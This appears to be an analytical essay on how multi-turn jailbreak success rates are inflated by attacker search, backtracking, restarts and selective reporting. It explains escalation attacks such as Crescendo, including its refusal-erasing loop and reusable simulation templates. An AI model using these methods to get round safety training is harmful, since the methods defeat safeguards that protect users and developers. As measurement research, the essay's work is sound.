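# Attacker Search and Selection Bias in Multi-Turn Jailbreak Success Rates

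## Escalation attacks and what their success rates are asked to show

A multi-turn jailbreak spreads a request over several messages to get a language model to produce something its developer trained it to withhold. Researchers who test chatbots this way often report success rates above 80%. Many readers, and some of the researchers, infer that if a model yields gradually under attack, its safety training probably weakens in any long conversation. Whether they are right depends on how the attacks work and what the success rates count.

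### Histories, refusals and small steps

Each time a user sends a message to a chatbot, the model receives the whole conversation history, meaning the user's messages and its own replies so far. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 multi-turn attack methods, describes an attack as a loop. The attacker chooses a message based on the history, and the target model, which is the model researchers are testing, replies based on the history and the new message. The message and reply then join the history, and a judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether the reply counts as a violation. The attack succeeds if the judge finds a violation at any turn within the attacker's budget.

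A jailbreak is one or more messages that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. An escalation attack is a multi-turn jailbreak that starts with harmless questions and moves to forbidden output in small steps. The best-known example is Crescendo, which the Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). They compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" tactic in psychology, where someone who has agreed to a small favour becomes more likely to agree to a large one.

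To illustrate the pattern, suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot with instructions never to reveal the murderer in a new detective novel. A customer who asks outright gets a refusal. Another customer first asks what motives are common in detective fiction, then which characters in this book have one of them. The chatbot lists four. The customer asks where each of the four was on the night of the murder, and finally asks for a short portrait, in the style of a closing chapter, of whichever one had no alibi. No message asks for the murderer's name, and each one after the first builds on the chatbot's earlier answers, but the last reply reveals who the murderer is.

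In an agent run, the model receives a task and then takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, while the software adds each result to the history. The user may write nothing after the first message. Such runs can go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI reports that it designed an internal model to work autonomously for very long periods, and that during limited internal use staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

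### From successful attacks to a claim about long conversations

The inference appears most plainly in the press. In the Euronews article *Most safety precautions for AI tools can be bypassed*, Desmarais (2025) wrote that AI systems "forget" their safety measures the longer a user speaks to them. The article covered *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco study in which Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight models whose weights anyone can download. Single adversarial prompts succeeded about 13% of the time on average, and multi-turn attacks about 64%. Chang and colleagues attributed the gap to the models' inability to keep up their defences over extended dialogues.

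Technical papers use similar language. *THRD* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes multi-turn attacks as methods that "systematically erode safety guardrails". *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) takes earlier attacks to have established that conversational context can degrade safety alignment. This second claim is fairly safe, because one example is enough to show that something can happen.

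Cisco's numbers support the general claim less than they seem to. According to Desmarais, the conversations ran to between five and ten exchanges, which is short compared with an evening spent talking to a chatbot. The multi-turn tests also differed from the single-prompt tests in more than length, because an attacker model adapted its messages to the replies, using tactics such as role-play and reframing refused requests. In *Proprietary Problems*, a later Cisco study of 15 closed models, Conley and Chang (2026) found that multi-turn attacks had a success rate 55 percentage points higher than single prompts against Gemini 3 Pro, but 35 points lower against Amazon's Nova Lite. Since the single prompts and the conversations were different attacks, neither gap isolates the effect of a longer conversation.

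Better evidence that earlier turns matter comes from a small experiment in the Crescendo paper. Russinovich and colleagues took a three-message conversation that leads Llama-2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure" or with "I", which usually begins a refusal. After both earlier messages, the final request had a 99.9% chance of compliance. Without the first message, the chance was 17.3%. When the researchers kept both earlier messages but replaced a pronoun in the last one with an explicit mention of the word, the chance fell below 1%. The earlier messages therefore changed compliance a great deal, but so did changing a word or two in the final request while the number of turns stayed the same. The researchers also chose a conversation they already knew worked.

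Li and colleagues distinguish two rival explanations. Under the accumulation hypothesis, the sheer volume of context weakens a model's safety behaviour. Under the organization hypothesis, the arrangement of the messages weakens it. In their tests on GPT-4o, asking outright succeeded 12% of the time, rephrasing the refused request over a conversation of comparable length succeeded 18% of the time, and gradual escalation succeeded 71% of the time. These results favour the organization hypothesis, but a conversation full of refusals may itself make a model more likely to refuse again, so the rephrasing condition is not a neutral test of conversation length. A second experiment had mixed results. Repeating mild questions worked as well as escalation against the older model Vicuna-7B (96% for both) but much less well against Llama-3 (46% versus 82%).

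The general claim about long conversations needs something close to accumulation, and it needs it to hold for people who are not attacking anything.

### Three rates

Many attackers in this literature also search. When the target model refuses, the attacker can backtrack, which means deleting the refused question and the refusal from the history and trying another question at the same point. The attacker can also restart, abandoning a conversation that isn't making progress and beginning a new one towards the same goal. The search budget consists of the turns, retries, restarts and strategies that an attacker may use on one goal.

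This makes the usual statistic, the attack success rate (ASR), harder to read than its name suggests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it normally gives the share of attack goals met, and a researcher can raise it by changing how many attempts count towards one goal. Other studies count runs instead: Conley and Chang report the share of individual attacks that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate is an estimate of some underlying probability, and that the probability has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as success, which goals are in play and under what conditions the attacker works. Varying only the last of these gives three different quantities:

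- The **searched rate** is the success rate of an attacker who may retry, backtrack and restart.
- The **single-pass rate** is the success rate of the same attacker in one conversation, with no retries and no deleted turns.
- The **ordinary rate** is the chance that a conversation or agent run with no attacker crosses the same line.

Published figures are mostly searched rates, and the claim about long conversations concerns the ordinary rate. The distance between them splits into two factors:

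searched / ordinary = (searched / single-pass) × (single-pass / ordinary)

The equation holds by cancellation, provided that neither the single-pass rate nor the ordinary rate is zero. The first factor is the effect of retries. The second is the effect of the attacker's choice of words, including the choice to bring up the forbidden subject at all. The comparison is meaningful only if all three rates are for the same model and the same line.

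Suppose that 60% of determined spoiler-hunters in the bookshop get the murderer's name if they can try as often as they like, and 20% get it in a single conversation. Suppose also that customers who are just chatting about books learn the name in one conversation in a thousand. The searched rate is then 600 times the ordinary rate, with a factor of 3 from repeated attempts and a factor of 200 from the difference between spoiler-hunters and ordinary customers. These numbers are hypothetical, and the real factors could be far smaller or larger. Unless someone measures at least one more term, a searched rate of 60% is compatible with almost any ordinary rate.

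*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) comes closer to a single-pass measurement than most work on jailbreaks. The researchers kept the harmful objective and general procedure fixed and tracked safety through the conversation, without searching for an attack suited to each model. Safety sometimes declined even when the measured pressure from the simulated user did not increase, which is some evidence for wear. But the simulated user pursued a harmful goal throughout, and the researchers describe the result as degradation under sustained persistence, not as an isolated effect of the number of turns.

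Errors by the judge can distort every term. For a single verdict on each conversation, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real violations that the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. In one of their examples two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected measurements come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. The choice of judge matters in practice too: *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares attacks under fixed conditions, found that measured success changed substantially from one judge to another.

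Judge errors distort low success rates the most. If a judge catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, the bookshop's searched rate of 60% becomes about 54%, which is a tolerable error. The ordinary rate of 0.1% becomes about 1.1%, nearly all of it false alarms, and the ratio between the two rates falls from 600 to 50. The searched rate can also be wrong because an attacker who keeps trying until the judge flags a reply gives the judge many chances to flag one by mistake.

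### Reaching the subject and crossing the line

The ordinary rate is itself a product. An ordinary conversation first has to reach the sensitive subject, and then the model has to cross the line once it is there:

ordinary rate = chance of reaching the subject × chance of crossing the line once there

If one bookshop conversation in 50 turns to the novel's ending, and one in 20 of those gives it away, the overall rate is the earlier one in a thousand. The attacker always steers towards the ending, so the earlier factor of 200 is a factor of 50 from always reaching the subject, multiplied by a factor of only 4 from succeeding more often once there (20% against 5%). In an agent run, reaching the subject corresponds to encountering a situation where a constraint gets in the way of the task.

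Drift, in the sense of boundaries wearing away, means that once a conversation reaches the relevant subject, the chatbot is more likely to cross the line late in the conversation than early on. The boundary has worn down if the chatbot gives the ending away in one case out of 20 at the third message and one out of five at the hundredth, but not if the rate is one in 20 at both points. Even at a constant rate, violations per conversation would rise with length, because a longer conversation has more occasions to reach the subject. Anyone who counted only violations per conversation would mistake this increase for erosion.

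OpenAI has made the drift claim directly, without relying on attacks. In a post about users in distress, it wrote that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long period, eventually give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The subject is the same at both points, so the example concerns whether the model breaks its safeguards once the subject has come up. The post gives no rate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) is more relevant to the chance of reaching the subject. It notes that among hundreds of millions of interactions, some involve people who are struggling, and that signs of risk may emerge only gradually.

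### Selection on the outcome

A school photographer has to bring back a smiling portrait of every child in a class of 30. The photographer pulls faces, takes a dozen shots of the difficult ones, deletes the frowns and comes back with 28 smiles, admitting that two children are missing. Because the photographer chose each picture for its smile, parents can learn from the album that this photographer can get nearly any child to smile, but almost nothing about how often the children smile during a maths lesson.

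A multi-turn attacker words its prompts to elicit compliance, and it can retry, restart or backtrack when the target refuses. Statisticians call keeping the attempts that worked selection on the outcome. Here the selection happens within each goal, among the turns and conversations that the attacker tried. Reporting a success rate obtained by search need not be dishonest, because a properly counted rate includes the goals on which the attacker failed.

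The same problem can arise when researchers build a test set. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, concludes that increasing the number of turns raises attack success. But it groups its prompts by the number of turns a successful jailbreak required, so a dialogue is in the six-turn group because it took six turns to succeed. Comparing the groups therefore cannot show how six turns affect a conversation that was not selected for its outcome.

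### Misuse by a persistent attacker

The searched rate is the right figure for a developer who wants to know whether someone with an evening to try will get forbidden output. Such a person will rephrase, go back and start over. Conley and Chang justify multi-turn testing because real adversaries iterate. Existing tools make this easy, and in their manual tests Russinovich and colleagues used the editing features of ChatGPT and Gemini to change a refused question and submit it again. The developer learns little from the single-pass rate and even less from the ordinary rate. The test should allow about as much searching as a real attacker would do, and it should cover the product that people use. Conley and Chang note that their figures describe base models, without the content filters and system prompts (standing instructions from the operator) of a deployed service.

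The dispute is only about whether the success rate found through attacker search also applies to users who are not attacking. A model could fail against nearly every persistent attacker and still behave well through months of ordinary conversation, if the sequences that defeat it never arise by accident. A model that has learned to recognise escalation could also stop most attackers but fail several hundred messages into a conversation with a user who never meant to steer it.

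## How attackers search and which conversations they keep

Readers can interpret a success rate only if they know what the attacker could do after a refusal and which conversations the researchers kept. Crescendo is a useful example because its inventors published the procedure in detail and other researchers have since run it under different limits.

### Crescendo's automated loop

Russinovich and colleagues automated the Crescendo attack with a program called Crescendomation, which needs only the target model's replies. GPT-4 writes the attacker's questions and serves as the judge. The attacker's instructions include examples of successful Crescendo attacks, so the attacker starts with strategies that have already worked.

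The program keeps one history for the target and another for the attacker. Both start empty, and the published pseudocode then repeats these steps:

1. The attacker model reads its own history and the target's last reply, summarises that reply and writes the next question.
2. The target replies to the question on the basis of its own history.
3. A refusal judge decides whether the target refused or a content filter blocked the exchange.
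4. If so, the program erases the question from the target's history and leaves the refusal out of it. The question stays in the attacker's log, marked as refused, and the loop moves on to the next round.
5. If not, the reply joins the target's history. The main judge scores how far it achieves the goal, another GPT-4 judge checks the reasoning behind the score, and the result goes into the attacker's log.

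The extra check in the last step handles cases where GPT-4 classified a reply as completing the task but did not label it a success because the content broke GPT-4's safety rules.

In the bookshop, the attacker might get answers about common motives and the four suspects, then ask which suspect lied to the police. The chatbot refuses, and the program deletes that question. The attacker still has the failure in its log and asks instead where each suspect was on the night of the murder. The chatbot now receives a history with three harmless questions and no refusal.

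Russinovich and colleagues ran the program ten times on each goal, with ten rounds per run and at most ten backtracks. It is unclear whether a refused question counts as a round. In the pseudocode it does, so a run could reach ten refusals only if the model refused in all ten rounds, and the limit on backtracks would never take effect. But they explain the limit as a way to keep the program from getting stuck in repeated backtracking, which would make more sense if only answered questions counted as rounds. A run can contain at most 10 questions if refusals count as rounds and 20 if they don't, so the program could ask up to either 100 or 200 questions per goal.

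The pseudocode also doesn't end a run after a success, although the text describes an attacker that continues until it succeeds. This discrepancy affects the length of the saved conversations but not the ASR, which is the share of runs in which the judge accepted at least one reply. Counting runs instead of goals makes a bigger difference. Against GPT-4, 56% of runs succeeded, but 98% of goals had at least one successful run.

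Each run begins with an empty log, so the attacker can't use earlier runs to improve later ones the way a person who restarts a conversation can.

### The manual version

For their manual tests, the researchers allowed themselves up to four attempts per task. They backtracked in most attempts, and opened a new chat where the chat service had no editing feature. Their results table covers ten tasks on seven systems and has 69 ticks and one cross, for Gemini Ultra and a methamphetamine recipe. Two of the ticks are starred because a filter in Google's chat service blocked the output, so the researchers confirmed the success on the same model without the filter.

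A task gets the same tick whether it took one straightforward conversation or four attempts with many edited messages. Readers therefore can't tell from the table whether a model complies every time or in one attempt out of four. The ticks do show that a working jailbreak exists for nearly every combination of task and system.

### One name, several search budgets

Other researchers use Crescendo as a standard attack, but not its original settings. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) used it against two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of them trained with circuit breakers, which interrupt the model when it starts to produce harmful text. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) collected 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models to test whether the early turns of a conversation reveal how it will end.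 The benchmark *MT-JailBench* includes its own implementation of Crescendo.

| Study | Search within one conversation | Judge of success |
|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | 10 rounds, at most 10 backtracks | GPT-4, with a second GPT-4 check |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | at most 10 turns and 10 backtracks | a language model with written success criteria |
| Ozmen and Majumdar | at most 8 turns and 2 backtracks | gpt-oss-120b, with a threshold of 0.8 |
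| *MT-JailBench* | retries a turn when the judge gives a score of 1 | a five-point judge that also scores two other attacks |

The number of conversations per goal varies too. Russinovich and colleagues ran ten, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran twenty for each model, and Ozmen and Majumdar ran two. Ozmen and Majumdar also used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters as the attacker, whereas the original study used GPT-4.

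All three studies report the share of runs that succeeded, which was 56% against GPT-4 in the original study, 54% against the circuit-breaker model, and 70% across Ozmen and Majumdar's four targets. The similarity between the first two rates may well be a coincidence, because the goals, the judge and possibly the number of questions per run changed along with the target. The rates therefore don't establish that circuit breakers make a Llama model about as resistant to Crescendo as GPT-4 was. Comparing the targets would require a fixed search budget, and preferably the same judge.

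### Five kinds of selection

Attackers and researchers select among wordings, strategies and the model's random replies. They also choose when to stop and which transcripts to publish. A study can prevent some of these kinds of selection but not others, so it helps to consider each separately.

A language model normally generates text with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature, so the same question can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. An attacker who repeats an unchanged question and keeps the answer has selected a result that occurred by chance.

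Repeating a successful attack helps show how much luck was involved. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, did this with attacks from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Participants planted instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an AI agent reads while doing a task. Each attack was a single planted text rather than an escalating conversation, but the same logic applies. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed. For the Claude and GPT models, 50% or more worked again. An attack that works half the time is still a real weakness, but counting only the success that got it into the collection makes it look more reliable than it is.

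Rephrasing is different, because a new wording can have a better chance of success every time someone uses it. As in the Llama-2 example, a word or two can decide whether the model complies. An attacker who can try several phrasings doesn't need to know in advance which one will work. An attack that succeeded by luck will often fail when repeated, but one that succeeded because of its wording should keep working, at least on the same model with the same history.

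Attackers also search among strategies and reuse the ones that work on other targets. One participant in Dziemian and colleagues' competition used a template that presented the whole interaction as a simulation with its own control panel. With minimal changes, it accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Successes against two of the models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2, rose sharply around the time participants discovered such templates. Attempts after such a discovery succeed more often even though the target hasn't changed. Ordinary users don't have tested templates like these, and most wouldn't use one if they did.

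When attackers stop as soon as they succeed, the length of a conversation depends on its outcome. In Ozmen and Majumdar's data, successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones used all eight. A simple classifier separated successes from failures with a score of 0.991, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it relied mostly on length. When the researchers compared only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long, the scores fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

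The same data show how a stopping rule can create a false trend. Of the 2,926 conversations that lasted six turns or more, 21.9% succeeded. The success rate for the whole collection was 69.6%, so nearly all of the other 4,599 conversations must have succeeded. Those conversations were short because the attacker had already succeeded, but grouping the data by length would suggest that the models are easier to jailbreak in short conversations than in long ones. *MultiBreak* also grouped its conversations by length and drew the opposite conclusion. Neither comparison is evidence of how a model's behavior changes as a conversation gets longer.

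Finally, researchers select which transcripts to show others or study closely. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five conversations in depth to learn how a model internally represents an escalating conversation. All five were successful attacks, which they had carried out by hand because the automated judge's definition of success did not always match theirs. As they restored more of the earlier turns to the history, the model's representation of the final, harmful reply tended to move closer to its representation of harmless text. Because they varied the history within each conversation, this is decent evidence about the effect of earlier turns in those five cases. It does not show whether the same shift occurs in failed attacks or in conversations that nobody is steering.

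Selecting transcripts also inflates the success rates later measured with them. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from 2,679 successful attacks and ran it against all the models in the competition. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 8.5% of attempts during the competition. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, the figures were 2.5% and 0.5%. The researchers note that this is to be expected, since every attack in the benchmark had already beaten at least one model.

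### Transcripts without refusals

Backtracking removes refusals from the transcript, so none appear unless the attacker runs out of backtracks. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot refuses half of all questions about the suspects, at random, and an attacker with unlimited backtracks wants five answers. The attacker will send ten questions on average, but the transcript will show only five questions and their answers. It would look the same if the chatbot refused nine questions out of ten.

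The attacker's log records each question the target refused, but the target's history leaves these out. If a researcher saves only that history, readers will see the target agree to every step and may well conclude that it offered no resistance.

Deleting refusals may also affect the attack itself. In an ordinary conversation, a refusal usually stays in the history, but a backtracking attacker shows the model a history in which it has always complied. If past refusals make further refusals more likely, each deletion both hides a failure and improves the attacker's chances on the next question. The prompts alone aren't enough to determine how large this effect is, but some people who attack models professionally have described it.

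### Human red teams

Red teamers are people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues from the AI company Scale AI gave experienced red teamers four defended versions of Llama 3 8B and 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They published the successful conversations as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset, which contains 2,912 prompts from 537 jailbreaks, an average of about 5.4 prompts each.

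Up to three people worked on each goal, for at most 30 minutes each. The first rated their own result as failed, partially successful or fully successful. After a partial success, a second person started from scratch without knowing what the first had tried. A reviewer then checked any full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third person made a fresh attempt, which another reviewer either approved or discarded. Finally, GPT-4o checked the approved jailbreaks and accepted 88% to 94% of them, depending on the defence.

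One goal could therefore receive 90 minutes of expert attention. Each red teamer had half an hour and could send as many messages as they liked and choose among three temperature settings. A successful attack took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, which leaves time for a good deal of trial and error.

The success rates, measured per goal, were 51.7%, 70.4%, 75.4% and 87.9% for the four defences, so the paper's headline figure of more than 70% holds for three of them. The strict review makes these rates conservative estimates of what the red teamers achieved. They still reflect a search, because a goal counts as one success however many conversations the red teamers abandoned on the way. The rates also aren't specific to escalation attacks. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but only one of the red teamers' seven broad tactics,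 a series of turns that each seem harmless, closely resembles Crescendo.

The same team also tested a model from which developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology. The red teamers had no time limit on individual questions and spent 240 hours on 43 questions, but they succeeded on only 51% of them. Li, Han and colleagues suspect that the red teamers lacked the necessary expertise.

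The public dataset omits some of what the red teamers produced. The published rates imply about 707 successes, 685 on HarmBench and 22 on the biology questions, but the dataset contains only 537. The difference is presumably the sensitive and export-controlled material that the researchers removed. They also withheld all of the models' replies, and the failed attempts are missing. Readers can use the dataset to study how successful attackers write, or send the saved prompts to another model, but they can't calculate how often such conversations fail.

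In an optional survey, red teamers described how they searched. One defence turned suspicious replies into gibberish, and a red teamer reported that a single gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation. The only remedy was to restart or to fork, going back to an earlier point and continuing from there. Another red teamer asked the model with this defence harmless questions to find out which words set off the gibberish, then started again with invented names for the forbidden things. A second defence was hard to bring back once it had started refusing, while a third would often become helpful again if the red teamer kept talking. These are recollections, and nobody measured the effect, but they suggest that deleting a refusal helps a lot against some models and little against others.

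### Data that include the failures

Public competitions can be more informative because the organisers also record unsuccessful attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest that Gray Swan held in spring 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents built on 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios. They could attack an agent directly in a chat, over one or more turns, or hide instructions in material that the agent would read.

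The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and a little over 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Yet the paper reports that participants elicited every target behaviour repeatedly, so the success rate per goal was 100%. The paper's main ASR, which divides successes by user sessions, is 12.7% overall, 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for hidden instructions. The 5.7% figure would be the better one to compare with the jailbreaks in this literature, because they are closer to direct attacks.

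The later competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed allows the comparison for individual models.

| Competition and target | Successes per attempt | Successes per goal |
|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, all models | 3.4% of about 1.8 million | 100% of 44 |
| Dziemian and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% of about 19,600 | 100% of 37 |
| Dziemian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% of about 12,000 | 35% of 37 |

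Claude Opus 4.5 withstood 99.5% of the attempts but still failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Readers need both figures, because someone who saw only the right-hand column might think that the model gives way about a third of the time, and someone who saw only the middle column might underestimate what a determined group can do with 12,000 tries.

What counts as an attempt depends on the organisers. In this competition, participants saw the agent's reply before deciding whether to ask for a verdict. They made 271,588 attempts, excluding exact duplicates, submitted 67,634 of them and had 8,648 accepted. The success rate is 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission, because participants did not submit most of their failures.

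A rate per attempt also differs from a single-pass rate. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. The average mixes beginners' first tries with slightly altered copies of a template that had already won. The 2025 competition gave people a reason to produce such copies by offering prizes for the number of successes. The later competition also let attackers see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and told them exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in the real world. Gray Swan has continued to hold these competitions, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so similar data should exist for newer models.

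At an earlier event, the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention, organisers counted whole conversations. Their slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 participants, 21 challenges and 17,469 conversations, with an average of 9.4 messages per conversation. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations that they believed had succeeded, and graders accepted 2,702. That is 15.5% of all conversations and 42.3% of submissions, although the slides give the second figure as 45.39%, which doesn't match their own counts. The totals don't show how many of the 21 goals participants achieved on each model, so they can't be used to calculate a rate per goal to compare with the others. Many of the challenges also weren't jailbreaks in the usual sense. The second most popular was to make a model get its arithmetic wrong, and models in 2023 could make arithmetic errors without an attacker.

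The most successful strategies at DEF CON were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting, according to the executive summary of the organisers' later report, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). They included asking for a story, proposing a role-play and speaking with authority on a subject. The organisers add that innocent users may do the same things by accident and get the answer they want to hear. Attackers' methods may therefore turn up in ordinary conversations too, but the DEF CON conversations can't show how often, because every participant had a goal to reach and a prize to win.

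## How repeated attempts raise a success rate

A small chance of success becomes a large one after enough tries, even if the attacker learns nothing along the way.

Suppose that a spoiler-hunter at the bookshop has a chance p of getting the murderer's name in any one conversation, and starts K separate conversations. Each conversation fails with chance 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds in the next, all K fail with chance (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

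1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% |

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds at first grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, then levels off towards 100%. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after about 0.7/p attempts, or about 69 attempts when p is 1%.

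### Goals of unequal difficulty

A published success rate usually covers many goals, and some are harder than others. If goal i has a chance pᵢ per attempt, the expected best-of-K rate, meaning the share of goals with at least one success in K attempts, is:

best-of-K rate = average over all goals of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K

Putting the average chance into the simpler formula gives a different answer unless all the goals are equally hard. Here are three sets of goals with the same average success rate:

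| How the difficulty varies | Average rate | Best-of-10 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | 89% |
| Half succeed 40% of the time, half never | 20% | 50% |
| A fifth always succeed, the rest never | 20% | 20% |

Retries raise the success rate only on goals where the target sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. For a given average single-attempt success rate, the best-of-K rate is highest when every goal is equally hard, because raising a goal's chance from 0% to 20% adds much more to its best-of-ten rate than raising it from 20% to 40%. The average therefore sets only an upper bound on the best-of-K rate for independent attempts, and the true rate may be far below it.

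### Crescendo's average and best-of-ten rates

Russinovich and colleagues published both figures for Crescendo and several rival attacks, with ten runs on each of 50 goals. Among the rivals, PAIR uses an attacker model to refine a single prompt, the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, and the Contextual Interaction Attack asks a prepared series of questions before the harmful one. The results date from 2024, and the models tested are now old.

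| Attack | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, best of ten | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98.0% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76.0% | 33.0% | 80.0% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86.0% | 35.4% | 88.0% |
| Contextual Interaction | 35.6% | 82.0% | 42.4% | 92.0% |

On GPT-4, PAIR has a higher average success rate than the many-shot attack but a lower best-of-ten rate. If every goal were equally hard, ten independent runs of PAIR would succeed at least once on 99.4% of goals. PAIR succeeded on 76%, so its successes must have been concentrated on fewer goals.

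The best-of-ten rates also shrink differences near the top of the scale. On Gemini Pro, Crescendo leads its closest rival by 40 percentage points in average success rate but by only 8 in best-of-ten rate. A fifth attack, Chain of Attack, has the same average and best-of-ten rates (22.0% on GPT-4). Russinovich and colleagues used its default settings, which involve parallel runs, instead of repeating it ten times like the others, so its 22% isn't comparable with Crescendo's 98%.

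Russinovich and colleagues use the average as their main ASR, noting that counting a goal as met after any successful run would have pushed nearly every result close to 100%. In a smaller test on 12 severe goals, Crescendo succeeded on each goal in at least 20% of runs. A goal with a 20% success rate would have an 89% chance of at least one success in ten runs.

But even in the average, the attacker has several chances per run, because a run succeeds if the judge accepts any one of its responses. If each of ten responses had an independent 8% chance of being accepted, the run would have about a 57% chance of success. The 8% is only an illustration, since responses in an escalating conversation aren't independent or equally likely to be accepted. The attacker could also erase refusals within each run, so the 56.2% average still includes the effect of the attacker's search.

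### The effect of erasing refusals

Backtracking is more powerful than restarting because the attacker keeps the steps that the target has already accepted. Suppose an attack on the bookshop's chatbot takes five steps, each a question that the chatbot accepts half the time. In a single pass, the chatbot has to accept all five questions, and the chance of that is (1/2)^5, or about 3.1%.

Now let the attacker erase up to b refusals. An attack of s steps succeeds if the target accepts s questions before it refuses b + 1 of them, which amounts to at least s acceptances in s + b questions. If the target accepts each question with chance q, the probability is:

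sum, for i from s to s + b, of C(s + b, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(s + b − i)

C(s + b, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the s + b questions the target accepts. With five steps, this gives:

| Refusals the attacker may erase | Most questions asked | Target accepts half | Target accepts a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.1% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 10 | 62.3% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 15 | 94.1% | 16.4% |

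If refused questions count towards Crescendo's ten rounds, an attacker who needs five answers can ask at most ten questions, and the success rate is 62.3%. If they don't count, the attacker can erase ten refusals and still have enough rounds left, which raises the rate to 94.1%.

An attacker who could only restart after each refusal would need about 90 conversations to match the 94.1% success rate. An attacker who can do both gains even more. If each run has a 62.3% chance of success, ten independent runs have a more than 99.9% chance of at least one success.

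Ten erasures multiply the success rate by 30 against the chatbot that accepts half of all questions and by about 500 against the one that accepts a fifth. In this model, search inflates the success rate more against stricter targets, so no fixed correction factor can convert a rate measured with search into a single-pass rate.

All of this assumes that every question has the same chance of acceptance, whatever happened before. A reworded question can have a higher or lower chance than the original. The chance may be lower because the chatbot is refusing the subject rather than the phrasing. Suppose that, for each step, it would either accept every wording or refuse every wording, with equal probability. A single pass would still succeed 3.1% of the time, but erasing refusals and rewording the questions would not raise that rate.

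On the other hand, the attacker may learn from a refusal what to avoid. If the first question at each step has a 50% chance but every rewording after a refusal has a 75% chance, an attacker with ten questions in all succeeds 88% of the time instead of 62%.

Small changes in wording can raise the success rate much more than repeating the same request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model paraphrase harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make the paraphrases work as jailbreaks. They estimated the chance of a harmful answer with importance sampling, a method for measuring rare events. For Llama-3.1-8B, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had a chance of about one in 8 million, so repeating it 10,000 times would almost certainly have failed. A paraphrase that asked for the "leading method"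 of encouraging "xenophobic stances" had a chance of 28%. That paraphrase was the most likely of the 25 to get a harmful answer, so it isn't typical, but an attacker would also keep the wording that worked best.

### Comparing rates with different numbers of attempts

What a success rate measures depends partly on the rule for combining attempts into one result per goal. The chance that one response succeeds is a different quantity from the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds, even when the model and the requests are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to judging which of two medical treatments is better by comparing three-year survival under one with two-year survival under the other.

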